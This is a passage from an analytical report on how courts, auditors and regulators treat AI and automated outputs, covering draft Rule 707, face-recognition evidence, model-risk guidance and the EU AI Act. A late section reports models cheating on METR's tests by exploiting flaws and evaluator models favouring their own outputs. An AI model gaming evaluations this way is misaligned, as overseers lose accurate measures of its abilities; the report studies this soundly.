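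Finally, under "deference to audit", a judge would check whether the agency had audited its use of AI according to set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and would defer only if it had. The audit would replace expertise as the reason for deference, so even an agency that knows little about machine learning could earn deference by commissioning a good audit.

Suppose an auditor picks 400 of the agency's claimants at random. Two nurses visit each of them without knowing the program's figure, and a panel settles any disagreement. The program comes within three hours of the nurses' or panel's figure for 370 people, but 18 of the 30 it gets wrong are among the 60 claimants who live alone.

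| Claimants in the audit | Number | Wrong by more than three hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living alone | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| Living with others | 340 | 12 | 3.5% |
| All | 400 | 30 | 7.5% |

A judge can use these results without understanding the program, by asking whether the sample was random, whether the nurses were unaware of the program's figure, and whether the agency has changed the program since. If the answers are satisfactory, the program's figure deserves considerable weight for a claimant who lives with relatives but little for one who lives alone, although the overall result is the same for both. A claimant who lives with relatives can still show that her own form was wrong, since the audit found errors in that group too.

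Caputo expects audits to make review cheaper overall, because one evaluation of a system can serve for many decisions. An audit like this might cost $400,000, or $20 for each of 20,000 claimants. Most of that would pay for 800 visits by nurses.

The proposal depends heavily on who sets the standards. An agency that could choose its own pass mark would be tempted to choose one its program already met. Courts could begin to apply part of the proposal without new legislation by treating a missing audit as a gap in the agency's reasons under *State Farm*. They would find it much harder to devise an accuracy standard for home care.

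### The gap that Rule 707 was meant to fill

The same idea has gone through several drafts as a proposed rule of evidence for federal trials. When an expert witness gives an opinion in a federal court, Rule 702 requires the judge to examine its reliability before the jury hears it. Lawyers often call this the *Daubert* standard, after a Supreme Court case from 1993. The side calling the expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

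- the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury or judge who decides the facts;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

If an expert uses an AI system to reach an opinion, the judge can examine the system under Rule 702. But that rule does not clearly apply if a party offers the output by itself, or through a witness who merely "pressed the button", as Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Jesse Furman is a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules. Without an expert, the party could rely on the easier authentication rules, including a certificate under Rule 902(13). It would be odd if a party could avoid questions about reliability by calling a witness who knows less.

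The committee's 2025 draft of a new Rule 707 tried to close this gap. Under the draft, a court could admit "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The draft applied only to evidence that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it, and it exempted simple scientific instruments. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting.

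### The objections

The committee held two hearings in January 2026 and received more than 70 written comments. In a 13-page letter, the Justice Department predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The department argued that existing rules already covered the evidence in question. This is partly right, because Rule 701 already stops ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that require specialized knowledge, and a careful judge could use it against an officer who knows only how to run a search. But the output might be submitted with a certificate and no witness. Law360 also reports that practicing lawyers warned the committee that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value.

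Furman reports that most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, worried that judges would apply the rule to location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Commenters also disliked the exemption for simple scientific instruments because nobody had defined them. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. That phrase makes the relevant distinction between a camera's recording of a face and a program's claim about whose face it is.

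Some opponents shared the committee's aim of keeping unreliable AI evidence away from juries. The Washington Legal Foundation, which promotes free enterprise and limited government, argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the draft would let more of it in. This concern is reasonable, because a rule for evidence offered without an expert might encourage parties to do without one. Others objected to borrowing the wording of Rule 702, which the committee had written for human witnesses. But separate standards for machines would cause another problem, because the same output would face one test if an expert presented it and another if no expert did.

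The draft also had supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, which said parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers explains in *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* that it endorsed the draft because AI output often works like expert testimony.

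### The May 2026 redraft

In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence. The new version uses a 2020 statute's definition of AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. It drops the exemption for simple instruments but does not apply to facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof. A party that wants to use AI evidence must give the other side reasonable notice.

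The redraft keeps the four requirements and adds a rule about how to meet them. The party offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances", the judge may rely on other proof for every requirement except helpfulness. The rule was a compromise between commenters who wanted an expert every time and those who thought unbiased validation tests could be enough.

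Under the committee's draft note, judges should consider whether the training data represents the population involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether the output can be reproduced. They should also consider whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether the other side has received enough information about how it works. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. However, an expert may overcome this by explaining how the developers trained the system and showing from validation studies that its error rate is low.

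Meeting all these conditions gets the evidence admitted, but doesn't require anyone to believe it. The draft note suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume evidence is reliable "simply because it was produced by a machine". Under the English presumption discussed earlier, a court assumes roughly the opposite.

The new definition may have made the rule too narrow. Horizon added up transactions and reported a total, which is hard to describe as a prediction, recommendation or decision. A prosecutor relying on a shortfall reported by a similar American system could argue that Rule 707 didn't apply and that the evidence only had to meet the lighter requirements for authentication. Roth's wording might have covered Horizon, since a claim that £20,000 is missing is a computer-generated conclusion.

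### What happened to the redraft

The committee agreed it would have to publish the new version for another round of comments before adopting it. On May 7, 2026, it postponed publication and decided to ask technology experts at its autumn meeting whether the rule was workable and whether courts needed it.

The committee held that meeting in Boston on October 15. The panelists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The 2025 draft had drawn the same objection, and changing "machine" to "artificial intelligence" had not resolved it. Most modern software, including a phone's camera app, contains some machine learning.

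The meeting did not revive the proposal. Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that by November 3, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules. Federal judges therefore still use the old rules, but they can ask the questions in the committee's note when they apply Rule 702.

### A face-recognition match under the redraft

Suppose a camera films a man robbing a pharmacy. Officer Hale uploads a still to a face-recognition program, which compares it with 5 million booking photos and ranks Mr Cole's first. At Cole's federal trial, the prosecutor wants Hale to testify that the program identified him. Hale knows how to upload a picture and read the list, but not how the program compares faces. If the redraft were in force, the judge would first have to decide whether it applied.

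The rule applies to the program's match. The program predicts which photos show the same person, so it meets the definition of artificial intelligence. Hale isn't an expert in face recognition. A human examiner who compared the two photos and declared a match would usually testify as an expert, so Rule 702 would cover the same conclusion from a witness. The judge can't avoid the rule by simply accepting that face recognition works, because people reasonably dispute how well it works on poor images.

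The jurors can compare the still with Mr Cole themselves, so the program helps them only if it is better at comparing faces than they are. Any resemblance they see does little to confirm the match, though the prosecutor may argue otherwise. The program searched 5 million photos for the face most like the robber's, so it would probably have found someone who looked like him even if the robber had never been arrested.

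**Sufficient facts or data.** The judge needs to know whether the still is clear enough, since the camera may have caught only half of the robber's face, from above. Hale can produce the still, but she can't show that the developers trained the program on enough faces like Mr Cole's, so the prosecutor needs the vendor's records or someone who has studied them.

To show that the program's method is reliable, the prosecutor could offer test results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that evaluates face-recognition software independently of the vendors. These would be much better evidence than a sales brochure. But the judge should check that the tests used the same version of the program and included images about as bad as the one in this case, because a low error rate on passport photos is poor evidence of how accurately the program identifies a blurred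 face under a cap.

Hale can help show that the program was applied reliably, because she can testify about whether she cropped or brightened the picture. The size of the search is a harder problem. Suppose the program wrongly matches two strangers only once in a million comparisons. A search of 5 million photos would then produce about five false matches on average. If the robber's photo isn't in the database, every match is a stranger, and the program still ranks one of them first. The prosecutor therefore has to show how often the top-ranked person is the right one in searches of this size, including searches for people who aren't in the database.

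**Proof and notice.** The prosecutor would ordinarily need an expert to explain all this, and Hale isn't one. A judge deciding whether to admit evidence can usually read documents that the jury may not see, so the form of the federal test results wouldn't prevent the judge from considering them. But this is an ordinary robbery case in which the prosecutor could have called an expert and chose not to, so it doesn't justify accepting the results instead. The prosecutor must also tell Mr Cole's lawyer about the match early enough for her to prepare a response.

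The judge should exclude Hale's testimony about the match. If the prosecutor finds a qualified expert and the test results are good, the jury may hear about the match and can still decide that the program was wrong.

The redraft would protect Mr Cole less if the police used the match only as a lead, as they usually do. Hale might put his photo in a lineup, and a frightened pharmacist might pick him because he looks like the robber. The prosecutor could then call the pharmacist and never mention the program, so Rule 707 wouldn't apply to the trial. The redraft also wouldn't help if Mr Cole pleaded guilty before any hearing on reliability, as many subpostmasters did.

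### Tests that vendors run on their own products

The vendor of a system often knows the most about it and has the most to gain from a good test result. It can publish a misleading result without lying. Suppose a program is wrong 10% of the time, and the vendor tests it on five separate samples of 100 cases and publishes only the best result. By luck alone, the published error rate will be about 6.5% on average. The published test would be genuine, and a judge who saw only that test could not detect the problem.

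An agency can largely prevent this by choosing the test cases itself and keeping the answers from the vendor. It should also require the vendor to disclose every test it ran, including those that went badly. In its note, the committee asks whether outsiders can test the system, for example under a research license. But many vendors are reluctant to reveal how their tools work (National Law Review, *Ai Forensic Tools*, 2026). A hearing on reliability would probably require their error rates, training data and validation studies. An agency can insist on these before it signs a contract, but a defendant who first hears of the program after his arrest has no such bargaining power.

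### The cost to poorer litigants

Some commenters warned that Rule 707 would favor parties who could afford experts. That depends on which side offers the evidence. When a prosecutor or insurer relies on a program against somebody with little money, requiring proof that the program is reliable protects the poorer side. But suppose Mrs Reed's lawyer, who works for a small legal aid office, uses an AI tool to analyze thousands of the agency's decisions and finds that the agency too often cuts the hours of people who live alone. Under the redraft, Mrs Reed would ordinarily need an expert to present the result, and the agency could object to the evidence simply because it knew she couldn't pay for one.

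Caputo's idea of reusing evaluations helps with part of this. If the agency has to publish its audit, Mrs Reed gets it for nothing. She may still need an expert to find its flaws, and spending $10,000 to challenge it would make little sense when the care she could recover is worth less. A court could appoint one neutral expert to examine a system that appears in many cases, and make the agency pay. Public defenders could also share the work, as long as prosecutors told them which systems they were using. But sharing is risky too, because once one judge has found a program reliable, others may admit it without re-examining the evidence, even if the first defendant's lawyer barely challenged it.

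### Frequent updates

A test result applies only to the version tested. A vendor that runs its program on its own computers may change it every few weeks, and customers may not notice. The agency then has a good test of last spring's version but none of the version that set Mrs Reed's hours. Caputo's dossier would at least reveal this, because it would record the versions.

Requiring a full new audit for every update would create the opposite problem. If a correction takes a year to approve, the agency will keep using a program it knows is wrong. Caputo himself complains that agencies are slow to change things now. Changing one number in the national standard for fine particles in the air recently took three years, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments. Software updates could face similar delays if every interested party could sue over whether an update was "material".

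A more practical rule would let the agency install a correction after a quick comparison on old cases, then check a small random sample of new decisions every month. The agency should change some of the old cases each time, or the vendor can gradually adjust the program to do well on those cases without improving on new ones.

### Audits that become a formality

Deference to audits could also fail as earlier safeguards did. Caputo argues that courts, unable to judge technical decisions, came to check procedure instead, and that agencies responded with ever longer defensive documents. Judges who can't evaluate an audit may likewise check only that one exists. Agencies would then buy the cheapest report that satisfied a judge, and auditors who failed too many systems would lose customers.

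A judge who knows no statistics can still look for signs that an audit could change an agency's decisions. One is whether the agency decided in advance what result would make it stop using the program. If it can't name such a result, it was probably going to use the program whatever the audit found. Another is how the agency responded to the errors the audit found. In the invented audit of Mrs Reed's program, 30% of the figures for people living alone were badly wrong. The agency would have earned some trust if it had read this and sent a nurse to everyone in that group. If it had filed the report and kept sending the letters, it would have shown that the audit made no difference to its decisions.

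Cross-examination would expose some weak audits, but the redraft of Rule 707 could leave nobody to cross-examine. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that campaigns on court rules, asked whether the other side can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial if no expert is there to answer questions about it. The expert might explain the system to the judge before the trial and never appear in front of the jury. Mr Cole's lawyer could read out the program's error rates, but she would have nobody to ask why the tests had used passport photos.

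## How regulators, auditors and professionals treat automated outputs

Auditors and regulators are better placed than judges to make people test software before relying on it, because they can question how a test was designed, such as why it used passport photos, without waiting for a trial. A company's auditor can demand test records before signing the accounts, and a bank examiner can return the next year to see what has changed. Their rules mostly require such testing, but the evidence on whether it happens in practice is less reassuring.

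### What auditors must check

A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of serious error. Nearly every figure in those accounts comes from the company's software, and auditors increasingly use their own software to analyze the figures. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, amended its standards in 2024 because it worried that auditors might run such an analysis and sign off on the accounts without enough evidence. According to the PCAOB, the amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so many auditors are first applying them to the 2026 accounts.

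Under the amendments in the Federal Register (2024), an auditor who uses one analysis for several purposes must achieve each one. Suppose a tool lists every sale over $1 million in the last week of the year. The list may help the auditor decide where fraud is likely, but someone must still investigate the sales to determine whether they were genuine.

Companies also give their auditors electronic copies of documents they received from outside parties, such as purchase orders and shipping records. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) sets out what the auditor must do before relying on them. The auditor must learn where the company got the information and how it handled it, then test either whether the company modified the information or the company's controls over it.

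Audit firms found this paragraph unclear. In its *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date* (2025), their trade body, the Center for Audit Quality, asked for a delay. Two months later the PCAOB kept the requirement but relaxed its enforcement. Its inspectors will not object to a missing test if the auditor concludes that there is no more than a "remote possibility" of a modification that would make the information unreliable. That is sensible for a stack of small invoices, but the auditor's conclusion may depend largely on the company's own account of how it handles documents. Even the full test only covers changes the company made, so a supplier's shipping record that was wrong when it arrived will pass.

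Auditors must test the accuracy and completeness of figures that a company's own system calculates, or test the controls over them. Testing controls can reveal problems that nobody would notice in the totals. In 2011 the Post Office's auditor, Ernst & Young, told the company's management to tighten control over the Fujitsu staff who could change Horizon. But auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors or owners, and a false shortfall of £20,000 would hardly show in the Post Office's accounts. An auditor can therefore reasonably accept a system's totals even though no court should convict someone on the basis of a single figure from that system.

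Auditors in many other countries follow the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its current standard on evidence, ISA 500, requires them to consider whether information from a company's systems is accurate, complete and detailed enough for its purpose. In August 2026 the IAASB proposed a revision. *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (IAASB, 2026) describes the new definition of audit evidence as suited to a digital environment. The board is taking comments until December 15, 2026, and plans to issue the final standards in the last quarter of 2027, according to its work plan (IAASB, 2026).

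### What audit firms know about their own tools

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, asked the six largest firms there how they approve and monitor their automated tools. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) covers BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC. All six tested tools before releasing them centrally, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected answer. Some firms had no formal written policy for this, and some older tools had never gone through the formal process.

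The firms knew much less about what happened afterward. None had formally measured how its tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used a tool, typically for software licensing. They usually retested a tool only when it changed, and generally relied on the person in charge of it to notice that a retest was due. One firm required a retest at least every three years. Only two wrote a tool's limitations into the approval document, while the others said they covered them in training and guidance.

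These answers date from 2024, and the firms may have improved since. They were already planning to adapt their approval process for tools that use AI, and, alongside the review, the FRC (2025) issued guidance on documenting such tools. But these firms audit many of the largest companies in the country and sell advice on controls to others. If they had not measured whether their tools improved their work, there is little reason to assume that a benefits office has.

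It is hard to measure how many errors a tool misses. Suppose a tool scans a million accounting entries and flags 200, and the team finds 20 real errors among them. The team then checks a random 300 of the other 999,800 entries and finds nothing wrong. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the highest error rate consistent with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is about three divided by the sample size. That is 1% in this case, so there could still be nearly 10,000 wrong entries. An easier test is to plant 100 errors in a copy of the data and count how many the tool flags, although this covers only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant.

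The IAASB has begun publishing a series of four guides for firms that use AI tools. The first was out by November 11, 2026, according to *International News* (2026), a news page of ISCA, Singapore's accountancy body. The IAASB expects to publish the last guide, on monitoring tools after release, in July or August 2027.

### Effective challenge in banks

American bank regulators have tried to make sure that someone inside the bank can challenge its models. In its 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve called this "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people with the incentives, competence and influence to find a model's limitations and get it changed.

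A reviewer can lack competence, incentive or influence while having the other two. The officials in Arkansas lacked the competence to find the errors in their care program. An analyst who will lose a bonus if a lending model launches late has little incentive to find fault with it. A skilled, independent reviewer lacks influence if managers can ignore the report.

On April 17, 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the guidance in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge, and the people who carry it out now need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organization to bring about changes. Independence replaces incentives, which were part of the old definition. The two differ somewhat, because a reviewer with no stake in a model may also have nothing to gain by examining it closely.

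The larger change is that regulators have said they will not criticize a bank for departing from the guidance, which contains no enforceable standards. They can still act if poor control over models breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. Regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also leaves out a lot of software. Programs that follow fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them don't count as models, so the guidance would not cover a bookkeeping system like Horizon, and the redraft of Rule 707 might not have covered it either. The guidance excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complained that this left bankers to sort out the riskiest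 systems for themselves.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled that gap in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order from October. The OCC (2026) suggests that banks could apply stronger controls to systems that might do more harm, however simple the technology. A basic program that can move money may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only helps staff write memos. The OCC disclosed that AI helped prepare the framework and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

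National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out that the framework creates no new requirements. But examiners are asking whether banks can track and audit what AI agents decide, and how they would shut the agents down, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank that can't answer may attract closer supervision even if it has broken no rule.

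The April guidance usefully says that even if a bank never sees an outside vendor's code, it should learn how the vendor designed the model and compare the model's predictions with what later happened. A lender can make that comparison because borrowers eventually repay or default, although it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A benefits agency has no such outcome to check, because nothing that happens to Mrs Reed next year will show that the right number was 31 hours.

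### The EU's presumption of conformity

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Its high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. A learned model that set Mrs Reed's hours in Europe would probably count as high-risk, but a program that only follows rules people wrote probably would not, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover such programs.

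A company can show that it meets the EU AI Act's requirements by following a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's official journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed under Article 40 to meet the requirements the standard covers. Regulators then defer to a process, as in Caputo's "deference to audit", except that for most high-risk uses, including benefits, the company assesses itself and needs no outside auditor.

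The presumption has some advantages over the English one about computers. It applies only to a system that somebody has checked against a written standard, and only to the requirements that standard covers. Regulators can also order a company to fix a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or rights.

Conforming to the AI Act doesn't make any particular output correct. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder had laid crushed rock under a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, which swells, and the floors cracked. EU law presumed that building products made to a harmonised standard were fit for use. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this presumption existed to help products move freely between countries, and did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the seller had supplied goods of proper quality.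 By the same reasoning, a court could find that a model gave Mrs Reed too few hours even if the model conformed to the AI Act.

The Act also regulates human oversight. Under Article 14, a company must design a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The awareness requirement is weak because a company might try to satisfy it with a warning in the manual, and whether knowing about automation bias helps people resist it is an empirical question.

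None of these duties applies yet. Those for benefits and other listed uses were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027, partly because the harmonised standards were late. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they take effect on August 2, 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the law making these changes took effect on July 27, 2026.

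### Directors who rely on a program

Someone who relied on a wrong output may also need to know whether their reliance excuses them. This question is separate from deference, because a court can reject the output without blaming the person who trusted it.

Delaware corporation law governs many of the largest American companies. Section 141(e) of that law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers and employees, or on outside advisers. The directors must reasonably believe that an outside adviser is competent in the matter, and the company must have chosen the adviser with reasonable care.

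The protection for directors who rely on reports or experts has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company at $55 a share after a two-hour meeting. They had heard a 20-minute talk from the chief executive and had no study of what the company was worth. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the talk was not the sort of report that protects directors, because the chief executive himself knew little about how the price had been set. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the same court listed ways a shareholder can defeat a claim of reliance on an expert, such as showing that the directors never actually relied on the expert, chose the expert carelessly, or missed a problem so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised.

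Suppose a board closes a factory because a program predicts that it will lose money. The statute protects reliance on an outside "person", and software isn't one. But if the finance director checks the prediction and presents it in a report, the board can rely on the finance director. The board might also argue that the output was one of the company's records, for which the statute requires good faith but doesn't mention competence. That could be a loophole, because saving a forecast to the company's files doesn't make it more reliable. A court that followed *Van Gorkom* would ask whether anyone presenting the number knew where it came from.

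### Doctors who follow or reject advice

Doctors have no equivalent of section 141(e). In the United States, a patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that the doctor fell below a reasonable doctor's standard of care and that this caused harm. A program's advice may support either side's case, but following it does not automatically protect the doctor from liability.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors judge doctors who accept or reject AI advice. Each of 2,000 American adults read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either a standard or an unusual dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the system recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors more favorably if they accepted the advice than if they rejected it. When it recommended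 an unusual dose, doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose.

In a later experiment on missed diagnoses, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues described a radiologist who failed to see a brain bleed on a scan (*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, 2025).

| What the AI tool did | Share who sided with the patient |
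|---|---|
| No AI tool | about 56% |
| The tool also missed the bleed | about 50% |
| The tool flagged the bleed | about 73% |

The difference between the first two figures is small enough to be due to chance, so making the same error as the tool protected the radiologist little, if at all. Participants blamed the radiologist more when the tool had been right. They were more lenient when they learned how often the tool raised false alarms, which suggests that some of the blame came from overestimating the tool.

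That assumption is natural because juries hear about a radiologist's mistakes and not the correct decisions. Suppose a tool flags 100 scans and only ten show a real bleed. A radiologist who dismisses the 90 false alarms and one real bleed has made 99 correct decisions out of 100, but the jury hears about the missed bleed. A cautious radiologist may respond by ordering another scan for every flag, which costs money and exposes patients to needless tests.

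Both experiments used short written stories. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together, any of which could change the results. But most claims never reach a jury, and if doctors and their insurers expect jurors to react this way, that expectation alone may discourage doctors from overriding the tool. Fear of liability would then lead doctors to defer to the tool, even though no court had ever approved that deference.

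### AI models that rate AI models

AI developers now use models to do some of the overseeing. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings behind these figures.

A company has few other ways to rate so much work, and it was right to disclose the method. One concern is that a model may favor work like its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that some older models scored their own summaries above those of others when human readers saw no difference in quality. Claude may not have the same bias to the same degree, but the finding is a good reason to check.

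Ordinary rating errors can also distort an index like this. Suppose Claude leads 10% of tasks, and the rating model identifies 90% of those but also labels 15% of the other tasks as led by Claude. It would report that Claude leads 22.5% of tasks. February's figure of less than 1% is some evidence against errors this large, because a model that mislabeled 15% of the other tasks would have reported a higher figure. But this holds only if the same model rated both months under the same instructions and the tasks were equally easy to classify. They may not have been, because it becomes harder to say whether Claude is leading or helping as it does more of a project.

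An outside evaluator could settle much of this by checking a few hundred randomly chosen tasks from each month. People who didn't know the model's ratings would rate the same tasks from the original records, using Anthropic's definition of "leads". The evaluator could then correct the index for the errors found. Having another developer's model rate the tasks would be cheaper, but two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

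Human evaluators can also have difficulty measuring what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Models sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in the test to get a passing score instead of doing the task. In June 2026, METR found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how cheating was counted, and it did not consider the figures robust.

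In a hypothetical example, a model attempts 20 tasks that would each take a person eight hours. It passes 12, but cheats on four of those.

| How the evaluator counts the four cheated tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As successes | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| As failures | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Leaves them out | 8 of 16 (50%) |

The estimate of the model's time horizon can therefore be above, below or exactly eight hours for the same behavior, depending on how the cheated tasks are counted. Counting them as failures makes sense for measuring how much work the model can do honestly. But the model might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating, so the lower figure could understate its ability. Someone worried about dangerous abilities has reason to consider the higher figure and the cheating itself as well.

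An outside evaluator would need the full records of the model's attempts before giving such a score any weight, because a list of passes and failures doesn't show how the model passed. The evaluator should also choose how to score cheating before seeing the results, and publish the scores under the other rules too. If a safety decision depends on whether the horizon exceeds eight hours, and the answer depends on the rule, the evaluator should report that the test was inconclusive.

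## The case that some decisions need a human decision-maker

Good tests can show that a program is accurate, but some lawyers and philosophers think that accuracy doesn't settle who should decide. Suppose an outside evaluator found that Mrs Reed's program got claimants' hours right more often than any nurse. They would still want a person to make the decision, because the agency is using public power over something she can't live without. Three arguments support this view:

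- the state owes people reasons from somebody who can answer for them;
- the legislature gave the power to a particular office, so whoever holds that office must use it;
- somebody must be able to depart from a general rule when it doesn't suit the case.

### Who is entitled to decide

The argument about office is the most fundamental, because it denies that good results alone can justify power. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, separate the questions of who holds power, how they use it and for what ends. A defendant can ask whether Magistrate Smith set his bail fairly and accurately, which concerns how she used her power. He can also ask why Smith may set his bail when Joe, who isn't a magistrate, may not. Joe might be better at predicting who will miss court, but that doesn't give him the authority to set bail. Stone and Mittelstadt call power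 legitimate when it is morally permissible for someone to hold it at all. Fairness, accuracy, efficiency and expertise can't establish that by themselves.

One example used to make this case is a friend who spends impulsively and picks risky investments. You might manage her money much better than she does, but you still aren't entitled to take it over.

The example is persuasive partly because the money is hers. Mrs Reed has no similar right to set her own hours at public expense, so someone else has to set them, and choosing the most accurate candidate seems more reasonable than it does in the friend's case. Raz's account of authority also supports this choice. Stone and Mittelstadt reject such accounts because they think people can object to being under someone's power even when that person uses it well.

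They don't think this objection is always decisive. South Africa's apartheid government had no right to rule, but it was still justified in enforcing the law against murder. By the same reasoning, an agency might be justified in using an unauthorized program to send emergency payments after a flood, though it should still seek proper authorization afterward.

Stone and Mittelstadt are mainly concerned with power that automation creates or moves. Mrs Reed's agency already had authority to set hours, but its vendor did not. If the vendor's engineers left out any question about who cooks her meals, they made policy without authority, as Colorado's programmers did. For the same reason, Stone and Mittelstadt criticize Calo and Citron, who tie an agency's legitimacy largely to its expertise. An agency could cure a lack of expertise by training its staff to understand the program, but the engineers'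 choices would still lack authority.

Stone and Mittelstadt consider three ways to make automated decisions legitimate. The first is consent, which must be informed and voluntary, but Mrs Reed can't take her claim to a rival agency. The second is public reason, John Rawls's idea that power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. But reasonable people disagree about details, such as how many harmless defendants a bail program may jail to prevent one crime. They are most hopeful about the third, democratic authorization. Legislators already authorize insurance companies and set limits on them without fixing each customer's premium, and they could do the same for automated systems.

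If a legislature did that for the benefits program, the argument about office would no longer be a reason to have a human decide any claim. It is an argument for an authorized decision-maker, who has to be human only where the law assigns the decision to a person. It worked against the cancellation of the humanities grants because Congress had given the power to the agency's chair. It would be much weaker under the Australian statutes that treat a computer's output as the responsible official's decision.

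### Reasons from somebody who can answer

People who make this argument think that anyone subject to public power should be able to discuss the result with somebody responsible for it. A letter can list every rule that produced Mrs Reed's 25 hours, but if she writes back that the sister who cooked for her has died, it takes an official to listen to her and either change the figure or refuse and take the blame.

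The argument supports having a human who can change the decision, but not necessarily one who makes it in the first place. The agency could let the program set everyone's hours and give an official the time and authority to deal with objections.

People also accept some important decisions that come without stated reasons. An American jury can convict a defendant without explaining why. Defenders of juries usually point out that jurors are ordinary citizens legally selected for the task. That defense supports the argument about office more than the one about reasons.

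### Room to depart from a rule

Any rule simple enough to write down will sometimes give a bad result, and English law has long required officials with discretion to allow for this. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the government could give companies grants toward new equipment, but had a policy of refusing them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each and received no grant for them. The House of Lords allowed the policy, on condition that officials remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A program with no place to enter a new fact can't meet that condition, so someone at the agency has to consider the fact instead.

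American law leaves more room for fixed rules. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a table that the Social Security Administration used to determine whether there were jobs a disability claimant could do. The table combined age, education, work experience and physical ability. The Court held that the agency didn't have to establish in every case which jobs exist in the national economy. Claimants still had a hearing about their own abilities and could argue that the table didn't fit them.

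This argument applies only where the law leaves something to judgment. If a statute gives everyone over 66 the same pension, an official who departs from the rule is breaking the law. Discretion also allows favoritism, because a nurse who can add hours for a bereavement can also add them for people she likes.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

European law has turned parts of all three arguments into a general rule. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The article has three exceptions:

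- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
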